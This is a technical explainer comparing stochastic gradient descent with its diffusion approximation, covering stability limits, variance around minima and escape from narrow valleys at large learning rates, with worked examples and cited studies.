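# Why SGD and its diffusion approximation can reach minima that generalise differently at large learning rates

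## SGD, its diffusion approximation and what it means to reach a different minimum

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard algorithm for training neural networks. It adjusts a model's parameters in a long series of steps, each computed from a small random sample of the training data. These discrete, noisy steps are hard to analyse, so theorists often study a diffusion instead, which is a continuous random process with the same average motion and noise covariance as SGD. The two behave alike when the steps are very small. With the larger steps used in practice, they can reach different solutions that fit the training data equally well but differ in their errors on new data. Much of the theory about how SGD's noise affects a model is based on the diffusion, so it applies to SGD only to the extent that the two match.

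### Losses, minima and basins of attraction

Take a model with parameters θ and a set of n training examples. For each example i a loss ℓᵢ(θ) measures how badly the model fits it, and the training loss is the average

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ).

Suppose a model predicts the same height θ for everybody, and its loss on person i in the sample is ℓᵢ(θ) = ½(θ − aᵢ)², where aᵢ is that person's height. The training loss is lowest when θ is the sample's average height. The generalisation error is the expected loss on a new example from the same source, here a person outside the sample. If the sample happens to include too many basketball players, the θ with the lowest training loss will, on average, be too high for other people.

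Gradient descent lowers L by repeated steps against its gradient ∇L, the vector of its slopes:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ).

The learning rate η scales the length of each step. On L(θ) = ½θ² with η = 0.1, a parameter that starts at 1 moves to 0.9, then 0.81, and so on towards the minimum at 0. If η shrinks to zero while the number of steps grows in proportion to 1/η, the steps approach a smooth path called gradient flow, the solution of dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

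Computing ∇L takes a pass over all n examples. Mini-batch SGD replaces ∇L with the average gradient over a new random batch of B examples at each step. In the height example with B = 1, each step moves θ a fraction η of the way towards the height of one randomly chosen person.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of L, and it describes how fast the slopes change around a point. Sharpness is its largest eigenvalue. For L(x, y) = ½(10x² + y²), the Hessian is diagonal, with entries 10 and 1, so the sharpness is 10. The valley is narrower along x than along y.

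A loss can have several minima, and the basin of attraction of a minimum is the set of starting points from which a given training rule ends there. Consider L(x) = ¼(x² − 1)², which has minima at −1 and 1 and gradient x³ − x. Starting from x = 2, gradient flow converges to 1, as does gradient descent with η = 0.1. With η = 0.5, the first step of gradient descent goes to 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, the other minimum, and the run stays there because the gradient is zero. A basin therefore depends on the training rule and its learning rate as well as on the loss. Under SGD, different runs from the same starting point can end in different minima, so a comparison between SGD and the diffusion has to compare their probabilities of ending in each minimum.

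The two minima of that toy loss are mirror images, but in a real model two minima could give different predictions, and one might generalise better. Measuring this exactly requires knowing how the labels were generated, as in a teacher-student model. For example, in *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models*, Fan and Wang (2026) draw random inputs x and use a fixed teacher θ⋆ to generate the labels y = σ⋆(xᵀθ⋆, ε), where σ⋆ is a known function and ε is noise. A second model, the student, learns from these examples alone. If the teacher is linear with parameters (1, 2), the input (3, 1) has the label 5 without noise. When the input coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, a linear student with parameters θ has a generalisation error of |θ − θ⋆|², which is its expected squared error on new noiseless examples. A related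 measure is the overlap, the normalised inner product of θ and θ⋆, which is 1 when the two point the same way and close to 0 for a random start in many dimensions.

### From a noisy step to a diffusion

The derivation starts by splitting the gradient of a batch into its mean and a remainder:

g(θ) = ∇L(θ) + ξ.

The noise ξ has mean zero because every example is equally likely to enter the batch. For batches without repeated examples, Hu, Li and colleagues (2017) derived its covariance in *On the diffusion approximation of nonconvex stochastic gradient descent* as (1/B − 1/n) C(θ), where C(θ) is the covariance of the gradients of single examples. There is no noise when the batch contains the whole dataset (B = n). When B is much smaller than n, the covariance is close to C(θ)/B, so making the batch four times as large roughly halves the typical size of the noise.

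One SGD update changes θ by −η∇L(θ) − ηξ. This change has mean −η∇L(θ) and covariance η²C(θ)/B. We now need a continuous process with the same mean and covariance.

The randomness in that process comes from Brownian motion W(t), a continuous random path that models a speck of pollen in water. Over any interval of length h, each coordinate of W moves by a Gaussian amount with mean 0 and variance h, independently of its past, so the typical displacement grows like √h. A stochastic differential equation dθ = b(θ) dt + S(θ) dW combines this noise with a drift b. Over a short time h, its solution moves by roughly bh plus S times the Brownian increment. This movement has mean bh and covariance SSᵀh.

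Now let one SGD update correspond to a time h = η. The means agree if bη = −η∇L, which gives b = −∇L. The covariances agree if SSᵀη = η²C/B, which gives S = √(η/B) C^{1/2}, with C^{1/2} the matrix square root of C. The result is the diffusion approximation:

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(η/B) C(θ)^{1/2} dW.

The diffusion approximation has several names. "Stochastic modified equation" goes back to *Stochastic modified equations and adaptive stochastic gradient algorithms* (2015). Hu and colleagues call it the "SGD diffusion process", and Nishiyama and Imaizumi call it "stochastic gradient flow" in *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* (2026). Homogenised SGD is a different equation, derived for many parameters at a learning rate that does not vanish.

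The diffusion approximation loses two features of SGD. First, it matches the mean and covariance of the noise but ignores the rest of its distribution. If the height sample consists of two people, one unit above and one unit below the average, the noise of a single-example batch takes only the values 1 and −1, while Brownian increments are Gaussian. Second, the drift of the diffusion changes continuously with the slope, whereas an SGD step uses the slope at its starting point for its whole length. The jump from 2 to −1 above is an example, and it happens even without noise.

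### What the small-rate theorems guarantee

Li, Tai and E (2018), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, made the approximation precise. Fix a time horizon T and a smooth function g of the parameters that grows no faster than a polynomial, such as the squared distance from some point. Write θₖ for SGD after k steps and Θ(t) for the diffusion at time t. Under smoothness conditions on the loss and its gradients,

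|E g(θₖ) − E g(Θ(kη))| ≤ Kη for all k up to T/η,

where the constant K does not depend on η. The proof compares one SGD step with the diffusion over a time η. The resulting averages differ by an amount of order η², and over T/η steps these errors add up to order η. This is closeness of averages, which mathematicians call weak approximation. Individual paths need not resemble each other, because the batches and the Brownian motion are separate sources of randomness.

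The guarantee is weak because, as Hu and colleagues point out, the exact noise matrix is unimportant for accuracy of order η. Even gradient flow, which has no noise, has averages within order η of SGD's, although the typical distance between the two is of order √η. The thesis *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) therefore compares gradient flow with two common diffusions by the coefficients of their order-η errors. The noise covariance matters at the next order. To reduce the error to order η², Li and colleagues keep the matched covariance and also correct the drift, replacing the loss L in the equation with L + (η/4)|∇L|².

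At a fixed learning rate, whether the bound Kη is useful depends on the size of K. Li and colleagues note that K generally depends on T, g, the number of parameters and how fast the gradients can change, but they do not estimate it tightly. If g is close to 1 around one minimum and close to 0 elsewhere, then E g is roughly the probability of being near that minimum, and Kη bounds the difference between the probabilities for SGD and for the diffusion. With η = 0.1 and K = 50, the bound is 5, which is uninformative because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. The theorem also assumes that the numbers of parameters and examples stay fixed as η shrinks. Fan and Wang found that SGD, the diffusion and gradient flow can reach different minima when both numbers grow together and the learning rate is scaled to match.

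The approximation theorem also leaves a gap at long times, because it holds only up to a fixed time T. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo, 2025) divides the diffusion's course into an early phase, in which probability collects around the nearest minimum, and a later one, in which noise carries it out again. Its lower bound on the average time to leave grows like B/η and its upper bound grows exponentially in B/η, so for small η an escape may well come after any fixed T. Hu and colleagues, who also derived exponential escape times, caution for this reason that, in the related case of saddle points, an escape rate for the diffusion is not yet a proof for SGD. *On uniform-in-time diffusion approximation for stochastic gradient descent* (2022) extends the approximation to infinite time when the expected loss is strongly convex, but such a loss has only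 one minimum, so the result can't help explain which of several minima SGD reaches.

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, explain why one cannot just run the finite-time theorem for longer: the diffusion's approach to its long-run distribution slows down exponentially as η goes to zero. They analyse the discrete algorithm directly, with the mathematics of rare events under weak noise. In the long run, they prove, SGD concentrates around the minima with the lowest "energy", a quantity that depends on the loss and on the statistics of the noise, and the lowest energy need not belong to the lowest loss. Their illustration is the Himmelblau function,

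f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁² + x₂ − 11)² + (x₁ + x₂² − 7)²,

which has four minima, all with the value zero. The height of the loss cannot rank them, and so the noise comes into it. The theorem assumes noise in every direction at every point. In a network with more parameters than training examples this fails, since, as Barbieri and colleagues note, the noise covariance has rank at most n − 1 and some directions receive no noise at all.

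### Why the equation contains only η/B

The learning rate η and batch size B enter the diffusion only through their ratio, η/B. The drift doesn't contain η because each update advances time by η. Each update adds noise with variance η²C/B, and there are 1/η updates per unit of time, so the noise variance per unit of time is ηC/B. Two runs with the same ratio but different learning rates are therefore coarser and finer discretisations of the same equation. Doubling both η and B halves the number of updates per unit of time but leaves the number of examples processed unchanged, so the runs should also match after each epoch (one pass through the training data).

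*Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues, 2017) makes this argument and says it holds "as long as the discretization approximation is justified". Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues trained an image-recognition network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, at two settings with the same η/B. One used η = 0.001 and B = 128, and the other used η = 0.005 and B = 640. The learning curves were very similar. Smith, Elsen and De, who call η/B the temperature, tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size on CIFAR-10 in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020). At small batch sizes the best η grew in proportion to B, and test accuracy stayed level up to batches of 512. At large batch sizes the best η stopped growing and accuracy fell. They attributed this to the curvature of the loss, which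 limits how large η can be before training becomes unstable.

The ratio η/B has other limits. The exact noise covariance carries the factor 1/B − 1/n, which differs noticeably from 1/B when a batch contains a large share of the data. The drift in the more accurate equation includes the term (η/4)|∇L|², which depends on η but not on B, so changing the batch size cannot compensate for the effect of η on this term. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (Ziyin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) analyses the noise of discrete steps near a minimum and explains why scaling η with B fails at large learning rates and at small batch sizes. The ratio also does not determine by itself the width of the minimum that SGD reaches. In Jastrzębski and colleagues' account, the width depends only on the ratio and the gradient covariance. In the numerical tests in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?* (Luo and Wang,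 2020), the Hessian was a separate factor, and the simpler account seemed to hold only in a special case.

### Two meanings of "large"

A learning rate can be large compared with the curvature of the loss or with the differences between batches. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ along a direction of curvature λ. It therefore diverges once η exceeds the curvature limit of 2/sharpness, where sharpness is the largest curvature. For the valley ½(10x² + y²), the limit is 0.2. Just below the limit, each update overshoots the minimum along the sharpest direction and lands almost as far away on the other side.

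*Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (Mulayoff and Michaeli, 2023) shows that the average position of SGD near a minimum obeys the same curvature limit. But the average can stay near the minimum while individual runs diverge from it in opposite directions. The mean squared distance from the minimum has its own limit, the noise limit, which is never higher than the curvature limit and can be far lower.

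The two limits can be far apart. Suppose 99 of 100 examples have a loss that does not depend on θ, and the last has the loss 50θ². The average loss is ½θ², which has curvature 1 and a curvature limit of 2. With batches of one example, most SGD steps leave θ unchanged, but on average one step in a hundred multiplies it by 1 − 100η. The mean squared distance from the minimum grows once η exceeds 0.02, so the noise limit is 0.02. With batches of 50 it rises to 1. The limits differ because the examples' losses have different curvatures. In the height example every person's loss has curvature 1, so both limits equal 2 however much the heights vary. Mulayoff and Michaeli prove that the noise limit never falls as the batch size B grows. They also show that it equals the limit of a simpler process that takes a single-example step with probability of about 1/B and a full-batch step otherwise, so the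 noise limit is often close to the curvature limit even with moderate batches.

Smith and colleagues call training "noise dominated" when the batch is small and the best learning rate is well below the curvature limit, and they expect the diffusion to describe SGD there. Their definition does not involve the noise limit, which a learning rate can exceed even when it is well below the curvature limit. In the 100-example case, η = 0.1 is a twentieth of the curvature limit but five times the noise limit for single-example batches.

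Both limits also vary from one minimum to the next. For example, the loss L = ½(θ₁θ₂ − 1)² has a minimum at every point where θ₁θ₂ = 1, and the sharpness there is θ₁² + θ₂². At (1, 1) the sharpness is 2 and the curvature limit is 1. At (4, ¼) the sharpness is about 16 and the limit is about 0.12. Gradient descent with η = 0.5 can therefore settle at (1, 1) but is unstable near (4, ¼).

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) showed that under full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness tends to rise to about 2/η and then hover there while the loss keeps falling. A fixed learning rate that was small at the start of training can therefore be large later on. Under SGD the sharpness levels off below 2/η, and smaller batches lower it further. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, attribute this gap to batch noise,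 which widens the oscillation along the sharpest direction and so pushes the parameters towards flatter regions. Their formula makes the gap proportional to the noise variance in that direction, so it would shrink like 1/B, where B is the batch size, if all else stayed equal. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, measured the gap in image classifiers and found no power law in B, which suggests that other relevant factors change with batch size. They found that the average curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's gradient was at 2/η whatever the batch size.

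### When SGD has settled

With a constant learning rate, SGD usually keeps moving around a minimum. At the average height, the gradient of the full training loss is zero, but the gradient for any one person generally is not, so the next step leaves the minimum. Mulayoff and Michaeli calculate how widely the iterates spread around the minimum and show that their expected squared distance from it and the expected loss both fall as η falls.

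This kind of hovering reveals little about curvature, and Andreyev and Beneventano distinguish it from the oscillation that starts when steps are too long for the local curvature. To tell which is occurring, they raise the learning rate or shrink the batch during training. Oscillation caused by noise alone widens somewhat and settles again, whereas oscillation caused by curvature makes the loss spike and the parameters move to another region.

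SGD can converge at a constant learning rate only when the minimum is an interpolating solution, where the model fits every training example exactly. Each example's gradient is then zero, so the noise and its covariance C(θ) vanish. If the learning rate is below the noise limit and SGD starts close enough to the minimum, it converges to it. Jastrzębski and colleagues estimate the average loss of a run that hovers around a minimum as η/(4B) times the trace of the Hessian, assuming that the minimum has zero loss and that the gradient covariance equals the Hessian. These assumptions cannot both hold exactly at the minimum, because with the usual non-negative losses, zero training loss makes every example's gradient zero, and therefore the covariance as well.

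For a model that does not interpolate, lowering the learning rate makes SGD settle. The iterates spread less widely and move towards the bottom of whichever basin they occupy by then. A fair comparison must also lower the rate in the diffusion, because otherwise it compares how widely the two processes spread rather than the minima they reach.

Different minima can also lie in the same valley. The solutions of θ₁θ₂ = 1 with positive parameters form one continuous curve, and models with more parameters than examples often have surfaces of exact fits. Two algorithms can then reach zero training loss at different points on the same valley floor, with no barrier between them, and still make different predictions on new data.

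## One-dimensional losses: oscillating around a minimum and leaving it

With a single parameter, we can calculate exactly how SGD and its diffusion approximation behave near a minimum. At large learning rates, the diffusion spreads less than SGD around minima where SGD can stay, and it stays at minima that SGD must leave.

### How far SGD spreads around a minimum

Take the loss L(θ) = ½kθ², which has curvature k and its minimum at 0. Let the gradient noise ξ have the same variance C everywhere, where C is the variance of the batch gradient and so already includes the effect of batch size. One step of SGD is

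θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηk)θₜ − ηξₜ.

The noise is independent of the current position, so the variance V of θ follows

Vₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηk)²Vₜ + η²C.

It stops changing when V[1 − (1 − ηk)²] = η²C. The bracket equals ηk(2 − ηk), and therefore

V = ηC / (k(2 − ηk)).

The diffusion for the same problem is dθ = −kθ dt + √(ηC) dW. Its variance obeys dV/dt = −2kV + ηC and settles at ηC/(2k). With k = C = 1, the two formulas give these variances:

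| Learning rate η | SGD | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.9 | 19 | 0.95 |

In the height example, k = 1 and, when B = 1, C is the variance of the heights. At η = 1, each step sets θ to the height of the person just drawn, so θ has the same variance as the heights, whereas the diffusion has half that variance.

Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2021), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived the SGD formula for any number of parameters without assuming Gaussian noise. In 10,000 simulated runs of 1,000 steps each, the variance of a single parameter followed their formula at all stable learning rates, while the diffusion's formula was acceptable only for ηk below 1. They also fitted a regression line to 1,000 data points in batches of 100, so that the noise came from the batches. Their formula was again much closer to the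 measured variance than the diffusion's, but slightly too high. They attribute the remaining error to the common approximation that the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian.

SGD's extra spread depends on curvature, which matters when a loss has several minima. On average, the loss exceeds its minimum by ½kV. This excess is ηC/4 for the diffusion, whatever the curvature, and ηC/(2(2 − ηk)) for SGD. With C = 1 and η = 0.19, SGD's average excess is 0.05 around a minimum of curvature 1 but 0.95 around one of curvature 10, while the diffusion's is about 0.05 around both.

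### Why the diffusion never overshoots

The factor 1 − ηk explains the difference. A noiseless step stops short of the minimum when ηk is below 1 and lands on the other side when ηk is above 1, because the factor is then negative. With k = 1 and η = 1.9, a parameter at 1 moves to −0.9 and then to 0.81. Noise makes this alternation less regular, but the correlation between one position and the next is still −0.9. At ηk = 2, the curvature limit, a noiseless step lands just as far from the minimum on the other side, so nothing offsets the new noise and the variance grows by η²C per step.

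Over the same time η, the drift of the diffusion multiplies the distance to the minimum by e^(−ηk). This factor is between 0 and 1 for every positive η, so the diffusion has no stability limit at ηk = 2.

A better drift cannot fix this. The flow dθ/dt = −aθ reproduces a noiseless step if e^(−ηa) = 1 − ηk, which requires

a = −log(1 − ηk)/η = k + ηk²/2 + η²k³/3 + …

The second term is the correction from replacing L with L + (η/4)|∇L|². Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, point out that such an expansion converges only when ηk is below 1. Above 1 no real value of a works, because a noiseless path in one dimension would have to stop at the minimum and so cannot cross it. If the noise covariance stays the same, the corrected drift also moves the stationary variance further from that of SGD. The variance becomes ηC/(k(2 + ηk)), which for k = C = η = 1 is 1/3, compared with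 1/2 without the correction and 1 for SGD.

On a loss that is not quadratic, gradient descent with a learning rate above the limit set by the curvature can keep oscillating near the minimum instead of leaving. The loss ¼(x² − 1)² has curvature 2 at x = 1, so the learning rate limit there is 1. With η = 1.1, gradient descent started near 1 settles into alternating between about 1.12 and 0.81, so it stays in the valley around x = 1 without converging to the minimum.

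### Examples with different curvatures

So far the noise has been the same everywhere. Now suppose there are two training examples, with losses ℓ₁(θ) = 0 and ℓ₂(θ) = θ². Their curvatures are 0 and 2, and θ = 0 minimises both. The average loss is ½θ², which has curvature 1, so the curvature limit on the learning rate is 2. The noise vanishes at the minimum, so SGD can converge there.

With one example per batch, each step multiplies θ by 1 or by 1 − 2η, with equal probability. The mean of θ² therefore changes by a factor of

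½[1 + (1 − 2η)²] = 1 − 2η + 2η²,

which is below 1 only when η is below 1. The gradient noise has variance θ², so the diffusion is dθ = −θ dt + √η θ dW. Its mean of θ² changes at the rate η − 2 and grows only when η exceeds 2.

At η = 1.5, SGD moves away from the minimum while the diffusion converges to it. Each SGD step either leaves θ unchanged or multiplies it by −2, so the distance from the minimum never shrinks and doubles on average once every two steps. In the diffusion, the mean of θ² falls by about half over the time of one step, and θ converges to 0. Above η = 2, the diffusion leaves the minimum only in the mean-square sense. The mean of θ² grows because a few rare paths travel very far, but almost every path still converges to 0.

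The same calculation gives the noise limit for any one-dimensional minimum. Suppose the examples' curvatures have mean k and variance v. For batches of B out of n examples, drawn without repeats, the batch curvature has variance pv, where p = (n − B)/(B(n − 1)). A step multiplies θ by 1 minus η times the batch curvature, so the mean of θ² changes by a factor of (1 − ηk)² + η²pv. This is below 1 when

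η < 2k / (k² + pv).

With both examples in the batch, p is 0 and the limit is the curvature limit, 2/k. The corresponding condition for the diffusion is η < 2k/(pv), which lacks the k² that comes from overshooting. The effect of this omission depends on the data. In the earlier case of 99 flat examples and one steep one, v is 99, and the limits for single-example batches are 0.0200 for SGD and 0.0202 for the diffusion. If all the examples have the same curvature, SGD's limit is 2/k and the diffusion has no limit.

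With d parameters, each batch has its own Hessian, and a step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by I − ηH_batch, where I is the identity matrix. The mean squared displacements and their cross terms form a d × d matrix, and SGD transforms this matrix linearly at every step. Mulayoff and Michaeli derived the learning rate at which it starts to grow:

η_noise = 2 / λ_max(A⁺D),

A = ½(H ⊗ I + I ⊗ H),

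D = (1 − p) H ⊗ H + (p/n) Σᵢ Hᵢ ⊗ Hᵢ.

Here λ_max is the largest eigenvalue, Hᵢ is the Hessian of example i, A⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of A, and ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. The derivation assumes that no example's loss curves downwards at the minimum. In one dimension A is k and D is k² + pv, so the formula reduces to the limit above. With d parameters the matrices have d² rows, so the exact limit is impractical to compute when d is large. Applying the one-dimensional formula to the sharpest direction gives an upper bound on the exact limit.

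Experiments on small networks trained on handwritten digits tested the theory. Large starting weights and a slowly rising learning rate forced SGD out of unstable regions until it reached a stable minimum. With batches of one or two examples, the sharpness at that minimum was well below 2/η, but a lower bound on λ_max(A⁺D) was almost equal to 2/η. With batches of 32 or more, the sharpness itself was close to 2/η.

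The noise limit concerns the mean of θ², which a few extreme runs can dominate. The course of a typical run depends instead on the average logarithm of the factors that multiply its distance from the minimum. If Gaussian noise of the same variance replaces the batch noise in the two-example case at η = 1.5, with the step length unchanged, the mean of θ² still grows 2.5-fold per step. But the average logarithm is now about −0.18, so a typical run's distance shrinks by about 16% per step and the run converges. With the real two-valued noise, every run that starts away from the minimum eventually leaves. The two kinds of noise have the same mean and covariance, so the different outcomes come from the shape of the noise.

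Schmid and Murray note that when curvature varies only a little between batches, typical runs can stay bounded up to a curvature about as far above 2/η as the mean-square threshold is below it. Mulayoff and Michaeli add that SGD did not converge far beyond the curvature limit in extensive experiments by others, although the weaker criterion would allow it.

### Two ways out of a narrow valley

Consider a loss with a narrow minimum at 0 and a wide one further to the right. Near 0 the loss is 5θ², with curvature k = 10 and a curvature limit of 0.2. At θ = 1 the curvature changes to −40, so the barrier between the minima peaks at θ = 1.25, with a height of 6.25. Beyond the peak, the loss falls towards the wide minimum.

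With η = 0.25, gradient descent multiplies θ by −1.5 at every step. A starting distance of 0.001 grows to 0.99 after 17 steps and 1.48 after 18, which is past the top. Gradient descent therefore escapes without noise, provided it does not start exactly at the minimum. Starting a thousand times closer adds only 17 steps. Escape also depends on the barrier's shape. If the loss bent over with curvature −10 on both sides, the tops would be 2 away from the minimum. Gradient descent could then get no further than 1.5 from the minimum, and it would bounce around inside the valley forever.

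A diffusion started in the same valley is pulled back towards 0 all the time, and it can cross the barrier only through an unusual run of noise. When the noise has constant variance C, the long-run probability density is proportional to exp(−2L/(ηC)), so the diffusion is rarely near the top of the barrier. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, give the classical formula for the average escape time, which goes back to the physicist Hendrik Kramers:

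T ≈ (2π / √(k_min |k_top|)) exp(2ΔL/(ηC)).

Here ΔL is the height of the barrier, and k_min and k_top are the curvatures at the minimum and at the top. The formula assumes that the noise is weak compared with the barrier and that the probability distribution inside the valley settles before an escape. In the example with C = 2.5 and η = 0.25, the exponent is 20, and the average escape takes the equivalent of about 600 million SGD steps. Halving η doubles the exponent and makes the average escape take about a billion times as many steps.

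Like the diffusion, SGD escapes slowly when its steps are small. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*, proved that the average number of steps to reach the global minimum grows exponentially in 1/η. Their proof applies to the discrete algorithm, so the long wait at a small learning rate is not an artefact of continuous time. They checked the result on a function of two variables with three minima, using 500 runs with Gaussian noise at each learning rate. The logarithm of the average time grew almost linearly with 1/η, at close to the predicted slope. The slope depended on the deepest trap that SGD might fall into before reaching the global minimum, even if that trap was off the direct route. However, the diffusion does not reproduce SGD's quick exit from a minimum when the learning rate passes the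 curvature limit.

The diffusion can still favour wide minima. If the noise variance is proportional to curvature, a narrow valley is also a noisier one. Xie and colleagues derive the escape time for that case:

T ≈ (2π/|k_top|) exp[(2BΔL/η)(s/k_min + (1 − s)/|k_top|)],

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the path. For the same barrier height, a larger k_min shortens the wait exponentially. In their simulations of a test function and of small networks, the logarithm of the escape rate changed linearly with B, 1/η and 1/k_min, as the formula requires. This preference is a matter of odds and waiting times, whereas overshooting sets a hard limit on the curvature of a quadratic minimum at which SGD can stay. Neither this formula nor the exponential escape theorem of Hu and colleagues applies at an interpolating minimum, where the noise vanishes.

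Liu and colleagues studied escape between these two extremes, where SGD is still stable but spreads more than the diffusion. They multiplied the loss by a factor r, which scales the barrier and the curvatures together. Under Xie and colleagues' formula, the escape rate divided by |k_top| should not depend on r, but in simulations it rose with r. An approximate formula based on SGD's wider spread reproduced the rise after Liu and colleagues fitted one constant to the data.

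### When overshooting leads to the wide minimum

Leaving a narrow valley does not guarantee arrival in a better one. Mohtashami, Jaggi and Stich (2022), in *Special Properties of Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*, give conditions under which full-batch gradient descent makes progress towards the wide minimum. Let a be the narrow minimum, inside a region M of diameter r, and let w be the wide one. Their lemma has four conditions:

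- Everywhere in M, the gradient pulls towards a with at least strength μ_a, which means that ∇L(θ)·(θ − a) ≥ μ_a|θ − a|².
- Around M, out to a distance r√(η²G² − 3) from a, the gradient pulls towards w in the same sense with at least strength μ_w. The constant S bounds how fast the gradient changes in this surrounding zone, and G bounds it everywhere.
- The narrow valley is much steeper than its surroundings, with μ_a > 2S²/μ_w.
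- The distance from a to w is at least r[1 + √((η²G² − 3)(1 − ημ_w))] / [1 − √(1 − ημ_w)].

Suppose gradient descent starts at a random point and enters M. If 2/μ_a < η ≤ μ_w/S², it will almost surely leave M and reach a point whose distance from w is less than |a − w| − r.

In the proof, the path must leave M because every step inside M multiplies the squared distance from a by at least 2ημ_a − 3, which is greater than 1. The bound G limits how far the last step from inside M can move it. The path then lands where the loss slopes down towards w, and because w is far away, the slope is steep enough for the next step to cross the whole of M. If the curvature is 10 in the narrow valley and 1 outside it, the lemma covers learning rates above 0.2 and up to 1. At η = 0.25, the wide minimum must be at least 19 times r away.

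As stated, these conditions cannot all hold for a smooth loss. The slope along the line joining the two minima must pass through zero somewhere between them, but the first two conditions rule this out. The inequalities in the proof use only bounds on the size and direction of the gradient, so the proof also works for a loss with a kink at the top of the barrier. Smoothing the kink creates a small region that the lemma does not cover.

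If the loss outside M also pulls towards w everywhere, gradient descent with a learning rate in this range converges to w from almost every starting point. With a learning rate below μ_a/G², it converges to a if it starts inside M. The distance condition excludes a case that Mohtashami and colleagues describe, in which the narrow valley lies at the bottom of a wide one. In that case, gradient descent repeatedly leaves the narrow valley and falls back into it.

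Mohtashami and colleagues also asked whether stronger noise could replace the larger step. Their test function has a wide minimum at 0, where the curvature is 2 out to a distance of 2.9, and a narrow one at 4.1 with curvature 900. The noise added to the gradient is uniform between −σ and σ. If the learning rate is below 1/900, noise can push SGD out of the narrow valley only if σ exceeds 360, the slope at the valley's edge. But a σ above 5.8 is enough to carry SGD more than 2.9 from the wide minimum, so noise strong enough to free it from the narrow valley also prevents it from staying near the wide minimum permanently. With a learning rate just below 0.5 and σ between 5.1 and 5.5, SGD overshoots out of the narrow valley and then remains within 2.9 of the wide minimum. The comparison keeps σ constant, so it does not rule out using strong noise to escape and then reducing it. They also observed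 a spike in an image classifier's loss that resembled an escape.

### Following the mean and the spread

Schmid and Murray's equations keep the convenience of continuous time but include overshooting. They do not describe a single noisy path. They follow the mean m and the covariance of the parameters over many runs of SGD. With one parameter, write V for the variance, k for the curvature of the average loss at m, and C and v_B for the variances of the batch gradient and the batch curvature there. Apart from a term for the correlation between batch gradients and third derivatives, the equations are

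𝒟m = −L′(m) − ½V L‴(m),

𝒟V = −2kV + ηk²V + η(C + v_B V),

where 𝒟 = ∂/∂t + (η/2) ∂²/∂t². The second derivative in 𝒟 is there because a step takes a finite time η, over which a smooth quantity changes by η times its first derivative plus η²/2 times its second.

The diffusion's variance equation lacks the term ηk²V. With that term included and no noise, the right-hand side is k(ηk − 2)V, which is positive when k > 2/η. With constant noise and k < 2/η, the variance settles at ηC/(k(2 − ηk)), the exact value for SGD. The growth rate is only approximate, because 𝒟 replaces the actual SGD step. For k = 10 and η = 0.25, the equation predicts that the variance grows about 2.4-fold per step, while the correct factor is 2.25.

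The mean m descends the slope of L(m) + ½V L″(m), with V held fixed when taking the slope. This expression is approximately the average loss over runs with mean m and variance V. When V is large, the second term pushes the mean towards lower curvature. Schmid and Murray show that in full-batch training this push can balance a tendency for the sharpness to rise, holding the sharpness at 2/η, as in the edge of stability.

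Schmid and Murray's one-dimensional example has a narrow local minimum and a broader global one. They started 10,000 runs close to θ = −4, with a standard deviation of 0.08, and trained them by full-batch gradient descent for 50 steps, so the only randomness was in the starting points. With η = 0.01, the critical curvature 2/η is 200, and the runs settled in the narrow minimum. With η = 0.1, the critical curvature is 20, and the runs left the narrow minimum and reached the broad one. The equations described the start of the escape but not the crossing to the broad minimum. The calculated variance diverged at the larger rate, so they stopped the calculation at step 4 and restarted it at step 7 with the mean and variance of the simulated runs.

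They then tested the equations on a two-layer linear network with eight parameters, comparing them with 800 SGD runs from the same starting point. At large learning rates and small batches, the equations matched the average loss much better than gradient flow. The equations correctly predicted when the parameter covariance would rise but overestimated its peaks, and the error grew as smaller batches made the parameter distribution more lopsided.

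The second test used a network with 4,753 parameters, trained to distinguish the handwritten digits 0 and 1. Schmid and Murray started 256 runs from the same partly trained network and followed them for 200 steps. The predicted mean agreed with the runs to within sampling error. Leaving out the covariance increased the error by about 4% to 13%, with the largest increase for the smallest batches in this comparison. The predicted total variance was correct to within 10% when the batch noise was low or moderate. With small batches, the distribution of losses across runs developed heavy tails, so a few runs dominated the variance, and at B = 32 some sets of runs diverged. Both tests compared the equations with gradient flow or with a version that ignored the covariance, but not with the diffusion, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from the term ηk²V.

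The equations assume that the distribution of parameters across runs is roughly Gaussian and narrow compared with the scale on which the gradient changes. Both assumptions fail when some runs stay in a narrow valley and others cross into a wide one. The distribution then has two peaks, and its mean may lie on the barrier between the valleys, where there are few runs. Schmid and Murray acknowledge that even adding higher moments would not capture this split. Their theory can therefore show when a minimum becomes unstable, but not what share of runs ends in each of the other minima.

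## Linear regression in high dimension: the diffusion matches SGD at large learning rates

With one parameter, the diffusion spreads too little and stays at minima that SGD must leave. In linear regression with many parameters, both errors become negligible, even at learning rates where batch noise strongly affects training.

### Training on fresh samples

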